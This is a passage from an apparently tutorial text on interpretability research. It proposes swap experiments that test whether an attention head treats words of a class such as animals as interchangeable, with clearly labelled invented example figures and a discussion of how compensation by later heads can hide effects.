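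The prototype claim implies that a head's contributions $f(t)$ for any two animals are interchangeable. One can turn this into an experiment as follows (a proposal, not a published result):

1. Fix a list of words in advance, such as 200 common nouns of which 40 are animals.
2. Run the model on ordinary text. Wherever the head attends to a listed animal, replace that token's contribution with one recorded at a different animal in another text. Keep the attention weights as they were.
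3. Measure how much the loss, the model's penalty for bad predictions, rises at those positions.
4. Repeat with the same animal taken from another text. This gives the cost of changing only the context.
5. Sort the 200 nouns at random into groups of 40 and repeat with replacements from the same random group.

These invented figures show the rise in loss for three heads.

| Replacement for an animal's contribution | Head A | Head B | Head C |
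|---|---|---|---|
| Same animal, another text | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Different animal | 0.003 | 0.018 | 0.001 |
| Noun from the same random group | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.001 |

For head A, changing the animal has an effect only 0.001 larger than changing the context, whereas substituting a noun from a random group has an effect 0.018 larger. The model treats the animals as nearly interchangeable. For head B, changing the animal has almost as large an effect as changing to a random noun, so the claim fails. No replacement affects head C, so the test provides no evidence about whether it merges animals, although it would appear to pass if the researcher looked only at the second row.

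A single random grouping isn't enough, because replacements within it could disrupt the model unusually little or unusually much by chance. If only 3 of 1,000 random groupings show as little disruption as the animals do, chance is an unlikely explanation. The random groups should match the animals in word frequency. They also contain some animals. With 40 among the 200 nouns, about one replacement in five still exchanges one animal for another, so the third row slightly understates the disruption from replacing an animal with a non-animal.

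The list should also include neighbouring classes, because random groups can't test the label. If replacing "cat" with "oak" hurts the model's performance as little as replacing it with "dog", the label "animal" is too narrow.

This test and the variance ratio $R$ can give conflicting results. A head may write clearly different vectors for "cat" and "dog" that differ only in directions no later layer reads, like the disconnected coordinate above. $R$ would then be high, but the swap would not change the loss. The swap can also raise the loss substantially despite a low $R$ if a later layer amplifies the remaining difference. Passing the swap test shows that the vectors have similar effects on the rest of the model on the text used, but not that the vectors coincide. Changes in loss can also cancel in the average, as they partly did in the ablation of the copy suppression head L10H7, so the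 researcher should also report the divergence between the normal and altered predictions.

### Swapping between classes

If later layers use the animal vector as an animal vector, a researcher can say beforehand how replacing it with the furniture vector should change the predictions. Words such as "drawer" and "shelf" should become more likely relative to words such as "fur" and "paw". If all furniture words share one vector, "table" and "lamp" should also cause the same change, which is a stricter test.

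In another invented example, each number is the average score of the chosen animal words minus the average score of the chosen furniture words, measured after "cat".

| Contribution in place of "cat" | Animal words' advantage |
|---|---|
| None (normal run) | 2.0 |
| "dog" | 1.9 |
| Average over all nouns | 1.4 |
| "table" | 0.7 |
| "lamp" | 0.8 |

Both predictions hold, since "dog" changes almost nothing and "table" and "lamp" have similar effects. "Table" lowers the advantage by 1.3, while the average lowers it by only 0.6, so the furniture vector does more than remove the animal vector. If "table" had lowered the advantage by 0.2 and "lamp" by 1.3, the change would still have been in the predicted direction, but the two words could not have shared a vector that later layers treat alike.

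This experiment replaces the head's whole contribution with another that the head produces, so it can't push the head's output along a direction that the head never uses. The new contribution may still be an unusual match for the rest of the stream, since the text and the other heads continue to indicate a cat, and some of the change may come from that conflict. Swapping in nouns from other classes helps check for this, because a general disturbance would not favour furniture words in particular.

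### When other heads compensate

Both kinds of swap can miss a real effect if later heads compensate for the change. Makelov and colleagues mention research on backup components, which do little on a task until an intervention disturbs the component that normally handles it. Earlier work had found such backups for the heads that copy the name when the model completes the sentences about Mary and John.

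Suppose a head raises the score of "fur" by 1.0 and a later head adds 0.2. When a researcher removes the first head's contribution, the later head adds 0.9 instead of 0.2. The total falls from 1.2 to 0.9, so the measured effect is 0.3, less than a third of the first head's direct contribution.

Compensation by later heads can make a head that keeps animals distinct look like one that merges them. After a swap from "cat" to "dog", a later head might restore the lost information by copying "cat" from the text again. The effect measured for head B in the first table could then fall from 0.018 to 0.004, close to head A's. If later heads compensated for every kind of swap, head B would look like head C, which seems to do nothing.

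To detect this, the researcher can repeat the swap while holding the outputs of all later heads at their values from the normal run. If the swap reduces performance much more under this condition, that indicates compensation. A smaller drop can occur because holding the later heads fixed also blocks any that normally read the animal vector and act on it. The results with and without the later heads held fixed should therefore be interpreted together. If the researcher already suspects a particular backup head, swapping its contributions at the same time is a more direct test.

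Heads in the same layer can't affect one another, because they all read the residual stream before any of them writes to it. But a signal can be spread across so many of them that no single head appears to matter. Wu and colleagues found this in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, where intervening on one trained direction in the output of the whole attention layer flipped about 48% of the answers about names. The best direction in any single head flipped none, and the two most important heads together flipped fewer than 20%. Counting flips can miss a head's effect, because the head can shift the scores considerably without changing the top answer. A swap test that records changes in loss would be more sensitive, and swapping several heads' contributions together could reveal a class vector that exists only in their sum.
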